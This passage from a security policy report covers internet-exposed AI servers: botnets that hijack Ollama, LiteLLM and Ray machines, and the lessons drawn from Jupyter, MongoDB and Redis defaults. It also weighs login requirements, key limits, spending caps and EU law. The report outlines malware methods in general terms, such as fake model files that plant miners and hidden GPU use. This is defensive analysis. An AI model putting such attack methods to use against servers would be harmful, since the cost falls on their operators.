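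AI software was one way in, and probably the main one. Black Lotus Labs believes that most victims ran vulnerable versions of AI programs such as LiteLLM and Ollama. But hundreds of the servers ran Gotenberg or the code-management tool Gitea, neither of which is an AI program. The evidence for how each machine was infected is also indirect. Lumen sees traffic on its network, and the first 900 victims' most common shared trait was contact with a Russian cryptocurrency-mining service. That contact is better evidence of which machines were infected than of how the malware reached them.

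*33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers*, from the security company Hunt.io, reports about 33,000 exposed LiteLLM installations. The 3,400 victims would be about a tenth of that number if they had all been LiteLLM servers, but many ran something else, so the real share must be lower.

Infected servers mined cryptocurrency and scanned for more victims. Black Lotus Labs warned that the attacker could also use the models on these machines or steal credentials, but it had not established that either had happened. An attacker who can work through hundreds of other people's servers is harder to block, since reporting one server leaves the others working.

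A similar program turned up in November. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) describes Linux malware that also finds its control server through a short poem online. Its newest versions pose as a source of models for Ollama. If an exposed Ollama server downloads one of the fake models, it receives a file whose name is meant to place mining software outside the model folder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent, did the analysis and wrote the report. The poems suggest a connection with PoeLLM, but the idea would be easy to copy, and nobody has established a link.

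### Cameras and AI servers compared

| | Devices infected by Mirai | Open AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Mostly households | Hobbyists, developers and firms, often on rented machines |
| Updates | Often difficult for the owner | Usually easy, but many operators don't install them |
| Who pays | Mainly the websites that the botnet floods | Mainly the operator |
| What attackers take | Bandwidth | Computing power, and sometimes keys and data |
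| How alike the targets are | Dozens of makers, with a few dozen shared logins | A few programs, often on standard ports |

Cleanup would probably be slower for AI servers than it was for cameras. People unplug cameras, but a rented server can run for months without a restart. Çetin and colleagues suggest that such a difference may explain why infections lasted so much longer on the business network than in homes. The newer malware also survives a restart. The program that Rogue Authority examined has five ways to come back, and the ShadowRay malware kept reinstalling itself. Among home customers, 74% got rid of Mirai without being notified, but that rate is much too optimistic for AI servers.

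Broadband providers could quarantine devices infected with Mirai, but the AI servers that stay online longest tend to be at hosting companies. A hosting company knows who pays for each machine and can cut off an infected one, much as the broadband providers did. No experiment like the one by Çetin and colleagues has tested quarantine on AI servers, and it might do more damage there, since a firm's website could be on the same machine.

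Easy updates have helped less than expected. A camera's owner may have to find the right file on the maker's website, while the boat-parts firm could update LiteLLM in a few minutes. PoeLLM still found plenty of servers without the fix. Ray had no update to install, so the operator had to put the control page behind a firewall.

Operators of AI servers have a stronger reason to act than camera owners did. The owner of an infected camera lost almost nothing, because the camera still worked and the damage fell on the websites under attack. ShadowRay's victims paid for the machines that the attackers used. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting one NVIDIA A100, a graphics card popular for AI, at $3 to $4 an hour, so ten hijacked cards waste $720 to $960 a day. But operators have to notice the attack before they can act on it, and the ShadowRay malware hid its use of the graphics cards,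 and Ray's monitoring page showed them as idle.

A botnet of AI servers can also be worth building at a much smaller size than one of household devices. PoeLLM's 3,400 servers are less than 1% of the number of devices in Mirai at its peak, but each can do far more work than a camera, and some hold credentials. Microsoft (2026) describes recent attacks on a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems, and notes that such systems combine passwords, access to data and the ability to run programs.

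AI servers are more alike than household devices, which makes them easier both to attack and to protect. Mirai's operators needed 62 logins because the devices came from dozens of manufacturers, and getting them all to change their factory settings would have meant dealing with companies in many countries. Attackers who target AI servers need to know only a few programs. But if Ollama, Ray and LiteLLM required operators to set up a login, most new installations of the programs these botnets have used would be protected, even if the operators didn't know why they needed one.

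## Which cheap requirements would remove most of the exposure?

If AI software required a login whenever an operator opened it to a network, about 40–85% of the model servers and tool servers that strangers can now use would probably be closed to them within two years. The rule would have to cover container packages, because they undid a similar rule in the past. Hard spending limits on AI accounts would probably prevent more financial loss than any other cheap measure, though they wouldn't close any of the open servers.

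These estimates rely mainly on evidence from older software. Several popular programs once let strangers in by default, and their makers changed this after attackers had found thousands of open copies.

### Jupyter's generated password

Jupyter Notebook lets people write and run code in a web browser, so a stranger who reaches an open copy can run programs on the machine. Since December 2016, new versions have generated a random secret that a visitor needs to get in. Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022), in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, scanned the IPv4 internet in June 2021 for 18 programs that give a visitor this kind of power. Six of them allow a rough comparison:

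| Program | Login by default? | Copies found | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's remote-control interface | No | 893 | 73.6% |
| Hadoop, for processing large data sets | No | 923 | 60.2% |
| Nomad, for running jobs on many machines | No | 1,231 | 59.2% |
| Zeppelin, a notebook much like Jupyter | No | 1,033 | 7.9% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Since December 2016 | 9,549 | 3.3% |
| Jenkins, for building and testing software | Since 2016 | 2,440 | 3.3% |

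Karl and colleagues conclude that users rarely change defaults, even for critical security settings. Jupyter's default seems to have prevented about 95% of the open copies when compared with Docker's interface, but just under 60% when compared with Zeppelin, which does the same job for similar users.

Karl and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the Jupyter copies that were still open. In one passage, most of them ran versions from shortly after the change, so somebody had removed the password. In another, very old versions made up less than 5% of all copies but 80% of the open ones. If the second account is right, more than half of the old copies were open, against about 0.7% of the newer ones. Even if every open copy were newer, only about 3.5% of the newer copies would have been open.

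Some users switched the password off. Karl and colleagues found many complaints from people who could no longer open notebooks they had used for years. A page on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, viewed more than 80,000 times, explained how to switch the password off, with a warning that this was very unsafe.

The default seems to have held up since. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) listed 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, an earlier version of their survey of 15 AI programs. They tested 379 of the copies without logging in. Some revealed their version number, but none answered a request to list or manage running code. With a sample of that size, as many as 0.8% of all copies could still be open.

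### MongoDB and the ransom notes

The database MongoDB once accepted connections from any address and required no password. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* noted in 2015 that older databases such as MySQL already accepted connections only from the local machine and had some form of login.

According to MongoDB's documentation, its official packages for the main Linux families accepted only local connections by default from version 2.6, and every build did from version 3.6. The 2.6 change didn't solve the problem. In July 2015, iTnews' *MongoDB admins accidentally expose 600TB of data* reported nearly 30,000 open servers. That December, Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* counted at least 35,000. The most common version among them was 3.0.7, so Shodan inferred that many operators had changed the safe default. Some may instead have installed a build without that default, since only the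 Linux packages had it at the time.

Attackers got to these servers before the full change. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers online that January, and attackers had wiped the data on half of them and left notes demanding payment. SecurityWeek puts the campaign's total above 33,000.

*MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026), published by the security company Flare, reports that only about 3,100 of more than 200,000 visible MongoDB servers were open by January 2026. That is about 91% fewer open servers than in December 2015, and both counts come from Shodan. The new default probably contributed, but so did the attacks, because an owner who has lost a database has a strong reason to protect the next one. The effects of the two causes can't be separated with these data.

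Servers can still be left open when a container image overrides a safe default. Morag found 763 ready-made images that configure MongoDB to listen on every address, with no login. Most had few users, but people had downloaded two of the projects more than 15,000 times each.

### Why Redis's protected mode disappointed

Redis keeps data in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, decided against making it accept only local connections. Redis usually serves other machines, so the restriction would have stopped it working for most users. He expected those who didn't understand the problem to fix it by accepting connections from anywhere.

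He instead built "protected mode", which Redis has had since version 3.2 in 2016. Redis listens on every address, but if the operator has set neither a password nor a specific address, it answers outside connections with an error message. The message describes the danger and lists four remedies. The first three turn protected mode off, and only the fourth is to set a password or a narrower address.

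In August 2015, before the change, the security company BinaryEdge found 35,330 open Redis servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015). *The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining* (Haber, 2020), written for the company behind Redis, gives later counts of 9,916, then 17,443, then more than 8,000, and credits protected mode for the decline. These counts are weak evidence of a steady decline because they come from different searches and the later ones rise before they fall.

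Later counts were higher. Censys' *Part 1* (2022) found 39,405 open Redis services, 11% of all the Redis services it found, and Wiz's *RediShell* found about 60,000, or 18%, in October 2025. Wider scanning explains some of the increase, since Censys found Redis on more than 2,000 ports. But Censys counted 30,956 open services on the standard port alone, not far below the 2015 total.

Container images are probably the main reason that servers running newer versions of Redis are still open. The official Redis image for Docker switches protected mode off, and Wiz found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis from an image. Many operators of these servers probably never knew that protected mode existed, though Haber assumed they had disabled it deliberately. Sanfilippo learned that some ready-made machine images also remove it because users find it annoying. He concluded that a default people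 can easily switch off would reduce incidents "by some percentage" but not make them rare.

Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) allows a rough estimate of that percentage. Of about 103,000 Redis servers, 75% required a login, 9% refused the scan because of protected mode, and 13% answered without one. So protected mode was blocking strangers at about 41% of the servers that had no password. The full effect must be larger, because the 75% would include servers whose operators saw the error message and then set a password.

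Elasticsearch, a search database, also began turning security on by default in version 8.0. In August 2015, 8,990 Elasticsearch servers were open, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers find 1PB data exposed misconfigured databases*, but there seems to be no comparable count from after the change.

### How long old installations last

A new default doesn't protect a server that nobody updates. Karl and colleagues rechecked the 4,221 open servers from their scan every three hours for four weeks. At the end, more than half were still open, about 43% had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 139 (3.2%) had been fixed and stayed online. Only 2.4% had installed a new version, so better defaults spread mainly as new servers replace old ones.

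People who run Ollama servers are also slow to update them. Malware Patrol's *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible* found that only about 7% of a sample of 4,400 ran the latest release. But a new default would probably reach most servers eventually. Only about 8% of the servers that LeakIX counted in February 2026 still ran a version older than a 2024 fix, so the other 92% had been updated or were new.

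### Why a local default isn't enough for Ollama

Ollama already listens only on the local machine by default, as MongoDB does. But thousands of operators have changed that setting, many because they want to use their model from another computer.

Requiring a key as soon as a server accepts outside connections would protect these operators. Ollama could generate a random key the first time it listens on any address other than 127.0.0.1, and refuse requests without it. When the boat-parts firm changed the listening address, the colleague's chat program would get an error asking for a key. The owner would copy the key from the server's screen into the program, and the firm would have remote access without having to know anything about firewalls. When the firm later moved to a rented machine with a public address, strangers would get the same error.

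The program could also refuse to listen publicly until the operator sets a password. This is easier to build, but people may choose a short one. In containers, where Ollama always has to listen on more than 127.0.0.1, the server wouldn't start without a password, which would give image maintainers a strong reason to turn the rule off for everyone. A generated key avoids the problem, provided that the image stores it somewhere that survives an update.

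The program should generate the key itself and show it only to someone with access to the machine. Some website software lets the first visitor choose the administrator's password, and Karl and colleagues found 345 unfinished WordPress installations where a stranger could have done so. The Californian and British password rules for household devices set a similar standard.

LeakIX estimates that the login check would take one setting and about 20 lines of code. Most of the work would fall to the people who write and use programs that connect to Ollama, because each program would need a place to enter a key. If the rule covered only network connections, it would not affect people who use Ollama on a single computer, but a malicious web page could still reach Ollama through a visitor's browser, as in the NemoClaw case. Anyone on the route can also copy a key sent over unencrypted HTTP, although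 a scanner elsewhere on the internet never sees it.

### A login in the tool-server kits

For MCP servers, the maintainers of the kits used to build them would have to make the change. Padilla argues that these kits should require a login by default. A new server would then reject callers without a token unless its developer had marked it as public. The developer of a public weather service, for example, would need to add one line of code. Platforms that give each new server a public web address could check that it requires a token or is marked as public before publishing it.

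For the boat-parts firm, a generated key would be a simpler default than OAuth, and it would avoid the self-registration flaw that Zhou and colleagues found on nearly every OAuth server they tested. Services with many customers need OAuth, because each customer should reach only their own data.

Requiring a login doesn't limit what a tool can do for someone who has logged in. The attacker who broke into customers' websites at Mittwald had an ordinary customer account, so requiring a login by default wouldn't have stopped the attack. Giving a tool database credentials that only let it read the tables it needs would limit the damage any caller could do, including the firm's own agent if someone tricks it.

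### Limits on keys and accounts

A stolen key works from anywhere, so closing servers doesn't stop an attacker from using it. Operators can make the key expire, limit what it can do, cap spending on it, or cancel it when it leaks.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a key. In the earlier example, a relay sent one request a second at 12.5 cents each. At that rate, a thief could run up $112.50 on a key that lasts 15 minutes and $972,000 on one that lasts 90 days. But very short lifetimes require work from the AI provider, which has to issue the keys, and from the developer, whose program has to keep fetching new ones. The firm's machine must also hold a longer-lasting credential to fetch them with, which malware can steal.

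Keys with narrow permissions need less upkeep. The key in the firm's customer-reply script could be limited to one cheap model and to requests from the firm's own network address, which would make a copy found on GitHub nearly useless. Cloud companies could limit whole accounts in the same way by keeping AI services off until an administrator enables them with a second login step. This would have helped the Mandiant clients whose intruders switched the services on themselves.

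A hard spending cap makes the provider stop answering when the bill reaches a set amount. A $200 monthly cap on the boat-parts firm's account would end the relay's use after about 27 minutes. An email warning at $200 wouldn't have the same effect if it arrived on a Saturday night. To enforce the cap, the provider would have to add up the cost as requests come in, which many providers don't do now.

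The cap also cuts off the owner. If a thief uses up the firm's $200 on the second of the month, its customer replies stop until somebody raises the limit, and a vandal could cause this on purpose. A separate cap for each key would confine the damage to one script. Large customers with unpredictable demand will want high caps or none, so the least burdensome requirement is probably to start every new account with a low cap that the owner can raise.

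Providers can also search public code and websites for their own keys and cancel any they find. Some already do this, so the main work would be extending it to newer providers, whose keys the filters often miss. This search can't find keys that malware has copied from a laptop, and it may come too late for a fresh leak. It works best for old leaks that nobody has noticed.

### Closed ports and automatic updates

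A hosting company can block incoming connections to a rented machine until the customer opens a port. Unlike ufw, this would also block connections to ports published by Docker. The main drawback is more questions to the support desk.

Blocking incoming connections by default would stop accidental exposure but not deliberate exposure. Sanfilippo describes people who rented a machine, found that they couldn't reach Redis, and opened the port to everyone. Amazon already blocks incoming connections to new machines by default, yet LeakIX counted 1,686 open Ollama servers there, though some were probably decoys. When a customer opens a port, a better default would allow only their current address and make "everyone" a separate choice. Companies that offer one-click Ollama templates could also include a generated key, without waiting for Ollama to change.

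Automatic updates would deliver a new default to servers whose owners never think about updating, though they don't close an open server either. Karl and colleagues found that website software was the most up to date of the five types they scanned, and attributed this to WordPress's automatic updates. The typical copy of website software was about a month old, compared with about 17 months for the typical notebook program.

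Automatic updates can deliver malicious code, such as the poisoned LiteLLM package. Waiting a few days before installing routine releases would reduce this risk, but urgent fixes can't wait. An update that suddenly required a login would break every program that connects without a key. Ollama could show a warning for a few versions first, though operators who never look at the server would miss it.

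### The case against

A simple built-in key wouldn't prevent anyone from leaving logins to a proxy, as Ollama's maintainers prefer. A stronger objection to requiring a key is that it's inconvenient. The experience of Jupyter and Redis suggests that people remove protection that gets in their way, and that one person's workaround can spread to thousands of others through a forum answer or a container image. Copying a key therefore has to take less effort than finding the workaround.

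A login might also give an operator the false confidence to put a server on the internet that they would otherwise have kept on the office network. If the login is faulty, as many OAuth setups and OpenClaw's token check have been, that operator is worse off than before. This is a reason to keep private servers off the internet even when they have a login, but not a reason to leave the login out.

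Some servers are open on purpose, such as public data services, demonstrations and models that volunteers share with strangers. Their operators would have to opt out. That is little trouble if the setting is clearly named, but a few other people would probably turn it on just to make an error message go away.

Warnings and better documentation would avoid these drawbacks, but there is little evidence that they work. Polynote, another notebook program, warns users on its download page, and all eight copies that Karl and colleagues found were open. This is weak evidence against warnings, because the sample is small and users who heeded the warning wouldn't appear in a scan. Censys found 406 machines that ran both password-protected and open copies of Redis, so their operators evidently knew how to set a password but still missed some copies.

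### Estimating the exposure removed

The estimate covers servers that researchers have confirmed will respond to a stranger. These are about 10,000 Ollama servers, which is the middle of the recent counts, and about 3,200 MCP servers from the scan by Zhou and colleagues. The estimate leaves out LiteLLM, Ray and n8n because nobody has published a reliable count of how many installations lack a login. It also leaves out most OpenClaw control panels, which already require a token.

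For each login measure, the share removed is the proportion of servers that get the new default multiplied by the proportion of operators who keep it on. The assumptions are for two years after the change:

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama servers that have the new default | 70% | 92% | High: LeakIX's count of old versions. Low: a guess, since long-lived servers update least |
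| Operators who keep the login, if containers include it | 59% | 95% | Jupyter against Zeppelin, and against Docker's interface |
| Operators who keep the login, if containers leave it out | 41% | 41% | Redis's protected mode |
| Open MCP servers built with the new kits | 60% | 90% | A guess, based on how quickly these servers come and go |
| MCP developers who keep the login | 50% | 90% | A guess, since many servers are public on purpose |
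| Open Ollama servers at hosts that leave ports open | 20% | 50% | Low: Hetzner, OVH and Contabo in LeakIX's data. High: the 64% of open servers that Karl and colleagues traced to hosting companies, minus Amazon's 14% |
| Share of those that operators opened by accident | 20% | 60% | A guess |

The estimate for leaked keys uses the website study by Demir and colleagues, in which working credentials had been public for 12 months on average. Depending on how their ages were spread around that average, 78–88% had been public for more than 90 days and would have expired under a 90-day lifetime. But many of the keys were in files that an automatic tool had assembled, and the same tool might publish the replacement keys too. If that happened half the time, the 78% figure would drop to 39%.

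The range for automatic cancellation also comes from that study. Emailing the owners reduced the number of working credentials by 26% in two weeks, and 83% of the apparent OpenAI keys no longer worked when the researchers found them.

| Measure | Exposure removed | Harm it would mainly prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Generated key when a model server opens to a network, including in containers | 41–87% of open Ollama servers | Stolen computing time and altered models |
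| The same, but not in containers | 29–38% of open Ollama servers | The same, for fewer operators |
| Login by default in MCP kits | 30–81% of open MCP servers | Stolen or deleted records |
| Closed ports at hosting companies | 4–30% of open Ollama servers | Stolen computing time and altered models |
| Automatic updates alone | None, but they would raise the first row to about 59–95% | Attacks through old flaws |
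| Keys that expire after 90 days | 39–88% of working keys on websites | Little, since thieves can spend a lot in hours |
| Automatic cancellation of leaked keys | 26–83% of working keys on websites | Bills from keys that thieves haven't found yet |
| Hard spending caps | None | Most of the largest bills |

Login requirements for Ollama, including its container image, and for MCP would together protect about 5,100 to 11,300 of the 13,200 servers, or 39–86%. If the container image left the login out, the range would fall to 29–48%. No other decision in the estimate makes as much difference. The figures for closed ports can't be added to these, because closing ports would protect many of the same servers.

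Ollama matters more than any other program because it accounts for most of the services that respond to strangers. When the results of the survey by Hou and colleagues are scaled up to all the programs they tested, Ollama's share of the responding services is about 94% by the 2025 version's figures and 88% by the 2026 version's. The two versions differ much more on the proportion of Ollama listings that respond, which was 80% of a sample in 2025 and 14.69% of the full set in 2026.

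### Exposure removed and harm removed

The measures that close the most servers differ from those that prevent the most loss. In an earlier example, a month's use of an open server was worth $20 to a thief, so all 10,000 open Ollama servers would be worth $200,000 a month. In the Jet Night case, thieves ran up nearly $1 million on one victim's account in under eight hours. A $500 spending cap would have prevented more than 99.9% of that loss, though it would not have closed any open servers.

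The comparison is rough because an owner who rents good graphics cards can lose far more than the $20 a thief gains, and because nobody knows how many bills like Jet Night's there are in a year. But Google Threat Intelligence Group describes victims with charges in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a few such bills would add up to more than the $200,000.

Closing servers also doesn't reduce every harm in proportion. If 87% of the open Ollama servers closed, a fast-scanning hijacked server would need about five minutes to find the next one instead of 40 seconds, which is still fast enough for malware to spread. There would be far fewer victims, but operators whose servers stayed open would be no safer, and resellers might send more work to their machines.

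The harm from open MCP servers probably comes from the small minority that hold real data, but the 30–81% estimate gives them the same weight as test and demonstration servers. If companies with real data are more likely than hobbyists to keep a default login, the share of harm prevented would be higher than the share of servers closed. It would be lower if those companies are the ones running old software they are afraid to update.

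## Who could make operators meet such requirements?

No single party could make operators meet these requirements. Software projects can reach the most servers, but no rule in force in December 2026 makes them add a login. The European Union's new product-security law comes closest, but its main requirements don't start until December 2027. They probably cover Ollama, because the company behind the program also sells a service through it.

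### Six parties and their reach

| Party | Open servers it can reach | What it can do today | Why it may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | Every copy that updates, perhaps 92% of Ollama servers within two years | Ship a login in the next version | Other programs that connect would stop working until someone changed them |
| Hosting companies | At most 25–52% of Ollama addresses | Close ports, warn customers, cut off machines | Support costs and annoyed customers |
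| Internet providers | 32–56% of Ollama addresses | Warn or quarantine customers | An open model server costs them almost nothing |
| AI companies that sell access by key | No open servers, but every account they sell | Cap spending, cancel leaked keys | A cap can interrupt paying customers |
| Insurers | Unknown, and few hobbyists | Make a login a condition of cover | Stolen computing time rarely leads to a claim |
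| Governments | About 30% of Ollama servers are in the EU | Bind software makers and hosting companies | Laws take years, and many operators are abroad |

The figures for hosting companies and internet providers are ranges because SentinelLABS sorted its Ollama addresses in two ways. If telecom networks and unlabelled addresses are left out, hosting companies could account for at most 25% of all the addresses by one method and 52% by the other. By either method, hosting companies and internet providers would both have to act to reach most of the servers, and some servers would still belong to neither group.

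A few hosting companies could make a good start, since four networks held a third of the open servers that LeakIX counted. The others are scattered. The SentinelLABS addresses were on 4,032 networks, an average of 43 per network over 293 days. A small provider with a handful of open servers has little reason to write a policy for them.

A hosting company has a stronger motive to act once a hijacked machine starts attacking others, because other networks may block the company's addresses. A stranger who only sends prompts to a customer's model doesn't create that risk. If the company charges by usage, it earns more until the customer disputes the bill.

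Insurers have a motive to enforce such requirements when their policies cover the likely loss. Suppose a customer's open MCP server has a 2% chance each year of leading to a $50,000 claim. The insurer would pay an average of $1,000 a year, which easily justifies a phone call to the customer. The same customer's open Ollama server might lead to no claim. Insurers also wouldn't call firms without cyber insurance, which probably include many of the smallest.

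The companies that publish downloadable models have less influence than their models' popularity suggests. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families in the SentinelLABS data by every measure. But a downloaded model is a file, and its developer can't add a login to it, watch how people use it or take it back.

### What the EU's law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU. It binds makers and sellers, so the boat-parts firm has no duties under it as a user. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The product requirements apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

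A model server appears to count as a product under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance treats software as a product if users obtain it and run it themselves, but not if they only use it remotely, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators will probably look to it, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by Jones Day, another law firm.

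The Act covers free and open-source software, including model servers, only if the maker supplies it commercially, such as by charging for it or by offering "a software platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services". Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports the same position in the Commission's guidance.

That description fits Ollama well. The program is free, but it also connects users to models on Ollama's paid service, and Rapid7 found such models listed on about 79% of open servers. No court or regulator seems to have considered the question, and Ollama could argue that the paid service is a separate business.

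Even if the Act covers Ollama, Ollama may not need a login. The Act requires a "secure by default configuration" and protection from unauthorised access by "appropriate control mechanisms", with authentication as one example. Ollama could argue that it complies because it accepts only local connections until the operator changes a setting.

However, a product must be secure under conditions its maker can reasonably foresee. Ollama's documentation explains how to open the server to a network, and thousands of people have done so. The case is stronger for Ollama's official container image, where the server has to accept connections from outside the container from the start. Official technical standards could settle the matter by specifying a login, because the Act presumes that products built to them comply.

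Even a favourable ruling would leave gaps. The Act applies to products already on the market before 11 December 2027 only if their makers later change them substantially, and a security fix normally doesn't count. Sites that only host software have no duties as suppliers, and a volunteer who posts an image with the login switched off and makes no money from it probably has none either. Such images undid much of the protection in Redis and MongoDB.

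A company that sells, under its own brand, a machine with Ollama installed would be the maker of the whole product. It would have to check the open-source parts and deliver the product with secure default settings, even if Ollama's own maintainers had no such duty. These duties could apply to some of the companies that Censys noticed installing Ollama for customers. If those companies only rent out access to a machine, they may instead be providing a cloud service, which a separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, covers for medium-sized and large companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists the overlap between the two laws among the problems that the Commission has not resolved.

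The reporting duty may already matter for Ollama. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a maker must report one when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the owner's permission. The US vulnerability database lists Ollama's missing login, and Rapid7 found traces left by strangers on thousands of servers. A regulator could argue that Ollama should have reported the missing login. Ollama's maintainers would presumably reply that a documented design choice isn't a flaw.

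EU countries can't add their own requirements for supplying products that the Act covers. Germany, which had the most open Ollama servers in Rapid7's scan, therefore couldn't pass a law requiring commercially supplied model servers to have a login. But public bodies and companies may set stricter terms for what they buy or use, so a ministry could require a login on its model servers.

The password laws for household devices in California and Britain don't fill the gap, because they don't cover programs that people download.

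### Standards and official advice

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. A European standard from the standards body ETSI now builds on the code, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by the British trade association techUK.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is not law, although most of its provisions say what developers and operators "shall" do. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, which makes it the agreed standard across Europe. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's listing, names no directive or regulation behind it. A contract can make the ETSI standard binding, and the standard encourages this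 by telling organisations to check that their outside suppliers follow it.

The standard doesn't require login by default. Developers and operators have to review their access controls and choose "appropriate measures" to protect models and the interfaces to them. Two other provisions would help more if people followed them. Operators have to reassess the risks whenever a setting changes, which would include Ollama's listening address, and justify in writing any use of a component that isn't well secured. But the standard defines an operator as a business or organisation, so the definition excludes a hobbyist running a model server at home.

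Government advice on agents is voluntary too. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists strong authentication among the steps to take before deploying an agent and recommends temporary credentials in place of long-lived keys. Its section on secure defaults is about agents that stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and doesn't recommend that software makers include a login.

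The agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and some of their advice would be hard for fifteen people to follow, such as having agents prove that they are running unmodified code. Their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work is simple but strict, and would probably rule out connecting one to the boat-parts firm's customer records.

The NSA followed in May with separate advice on tool servers. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says authentication and authorisation are necessary but warns that established defences don't cover all the risks agents bring.

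| Rule or advice | Who has to follow it in December 2026 | Does it require a login by default? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial makers, for reporting only; product requirements start in December 2027 | Not explicitly, but it requires secure defaults and access control |
| UK code of practice | Nobody | No |
| ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | No |
| Joint guidance on agents | Nobody | No, though it recommends strong authentication |
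| NSA advice on MCP | Nobody | No, though it calls authentication necessary |

European data protection law binds operators. If the boat-parts firm left customer records open through an MCP server, it would probably be breaking its duty to protect them, whatever the software's default settings. The duty doesn't cover an open model server that holds no personal data, and regulators usually learn of a failure only after someone reports it.

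### Do warnings work?

Anyone with a scanner can warn owners without waiting for a law. Researchers have tested such warnings for other kinds of machines by comparing owners they warned with owners they didn't.

| Experiment | Problem | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore (2012), *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* | Websites spreading malware | 62% after 16 days | 45% |
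| Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014), *The Matter of Heartbleed* | Servers with a serious flaw in their encryption software | 39.5% after a little over a week | 26.8% |

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, ran the most detailed comparison of notification methods. They contacted thousands of parties about industrial control systems open to the internet, firewalls that didn't cover IPv6, and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. They varied who received the message, how detailed it was and what language it was in. Detailed messages sent directly to the contact listed for the network worked best, leading about 11% more of the contacts to act than in the group that got no message. Most contacts did nothing, many who acted fixed only some of their machines, and repeating the message didn't help.

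If warnings led 11% more of the owners of 10,000 open Ollama servers to close them, about 1,100 more servers would be closed. The true number might be lower, because the 11% counts contacts who took some action, not machines they secured. Requiring a login by default, including in containers, would protect an estimated 4,100 to 8,700 of the 10,000. Warnings are still useful in the meantime because they can reach owners of old installations that never update.

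No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of warning owners of open model servers. The closest evidence comes from Demir and colleagues' email campaign about exposed keys, but it had no unwarned group for comparison. LeakIX lets owners set up alerts for their own addresses, but owners who sign up already suspect a problem.

A single hosting company could run the missing experiment. LeakIX counted 1,004 open servers at Hetzner. Hetzner could warn a random half of those customers and compare the two groups after a month. If 35% of the warned customers and 25% of the others had closed their servers, the difference would be about 50 servers, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

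### Owners whom nobody can name

A scan shows an open server's address, and public records usually show which hosting company holds that address. The owner's name is in the hosting company's billing records, so the people who find the server don't know whose it is, and the hosting company may not know that it is open. To warn the boat-parts firm, a researcher has to write to its hosting company and hope that somebody passes the message on.

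SentinelLABS calls nearly a fifth of the servers anonymous because its data had no label for their type of network. This overstates the problem somewhat, since a company may still hold the address and may well be able to identify its customer. Small hosting companies can shut off a machine, and the Dutch-led quarantine study showed that a broadband provider can reach people at home, although SentinelLABS says that the means of control available to large cloud companies often don't exist in these settings. Outsiders lack the authority to make these companies act.

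Changing addresses are a harder obstacle. By the time a warning arrives, the address may belong to another customer, so the provider needs the exact time of the scan to find the right person. If a reseller sits between the hosting company and the owner, the warning can also get lost there.

Leaving a note on the server would bypass the provider, but altering somebody's machine without permission is illegal in many countries. The note might not work anyway, because some owners have left strangers' markers in their model lists for months.

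Ollama can reach some owners more easily than any researcher can. People who use its paid models sign in to an account, so the company could email them, or show a warning in the program, when their server is open to the internet.

### Should maintainers answer for other people's installations?

LeakIX argues that software makers have to expect ordinary users to make mistakes. It says Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch all defended their open defaults as suitable for trusted networks until the damage forced a change. Whoever is to blame, changing one default protects thousands of operators.

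Ollama's maintainers see a login as outside the program's purpose. One of them wrote in January 2025 that "ollama is an LLM inference engine" and that other projects add other functions. Its founder was less firm when he turned down the contributor's login code and recommended a proxy "for the time being". LeakIX reports that several more attempts to add a login had stalled or been rejected by February 2025.

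Anyscale, the company founded by Ray's creators, gave a different reason. In November 2023 it said the missing login was a long-standing design decision, because Ray exists to run its users' code. It also said it planned to offer a login as an extra layer of defence. Ray gained one in late 2025, but operators had to switch it on.

Ray's reason makes sense for users who already have access, since a login can't make a malicious colleague's code safe. It is weaker for strangers on the internet, because a login would have kept them out of the servers attacked in the ShadowRay campaigns. A login would be easier to justify for Ollama, because its users need only the models, not the ability to run any program.

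Maintainers can also fairly object that they don't write the hosting companies' templates or other people's container images, and that they can't see where their software ends up. Many of them give it away. If volunteers had to answer for every careless installation, some would stop publishing, and operators would lose the updates that keep their servers safe.

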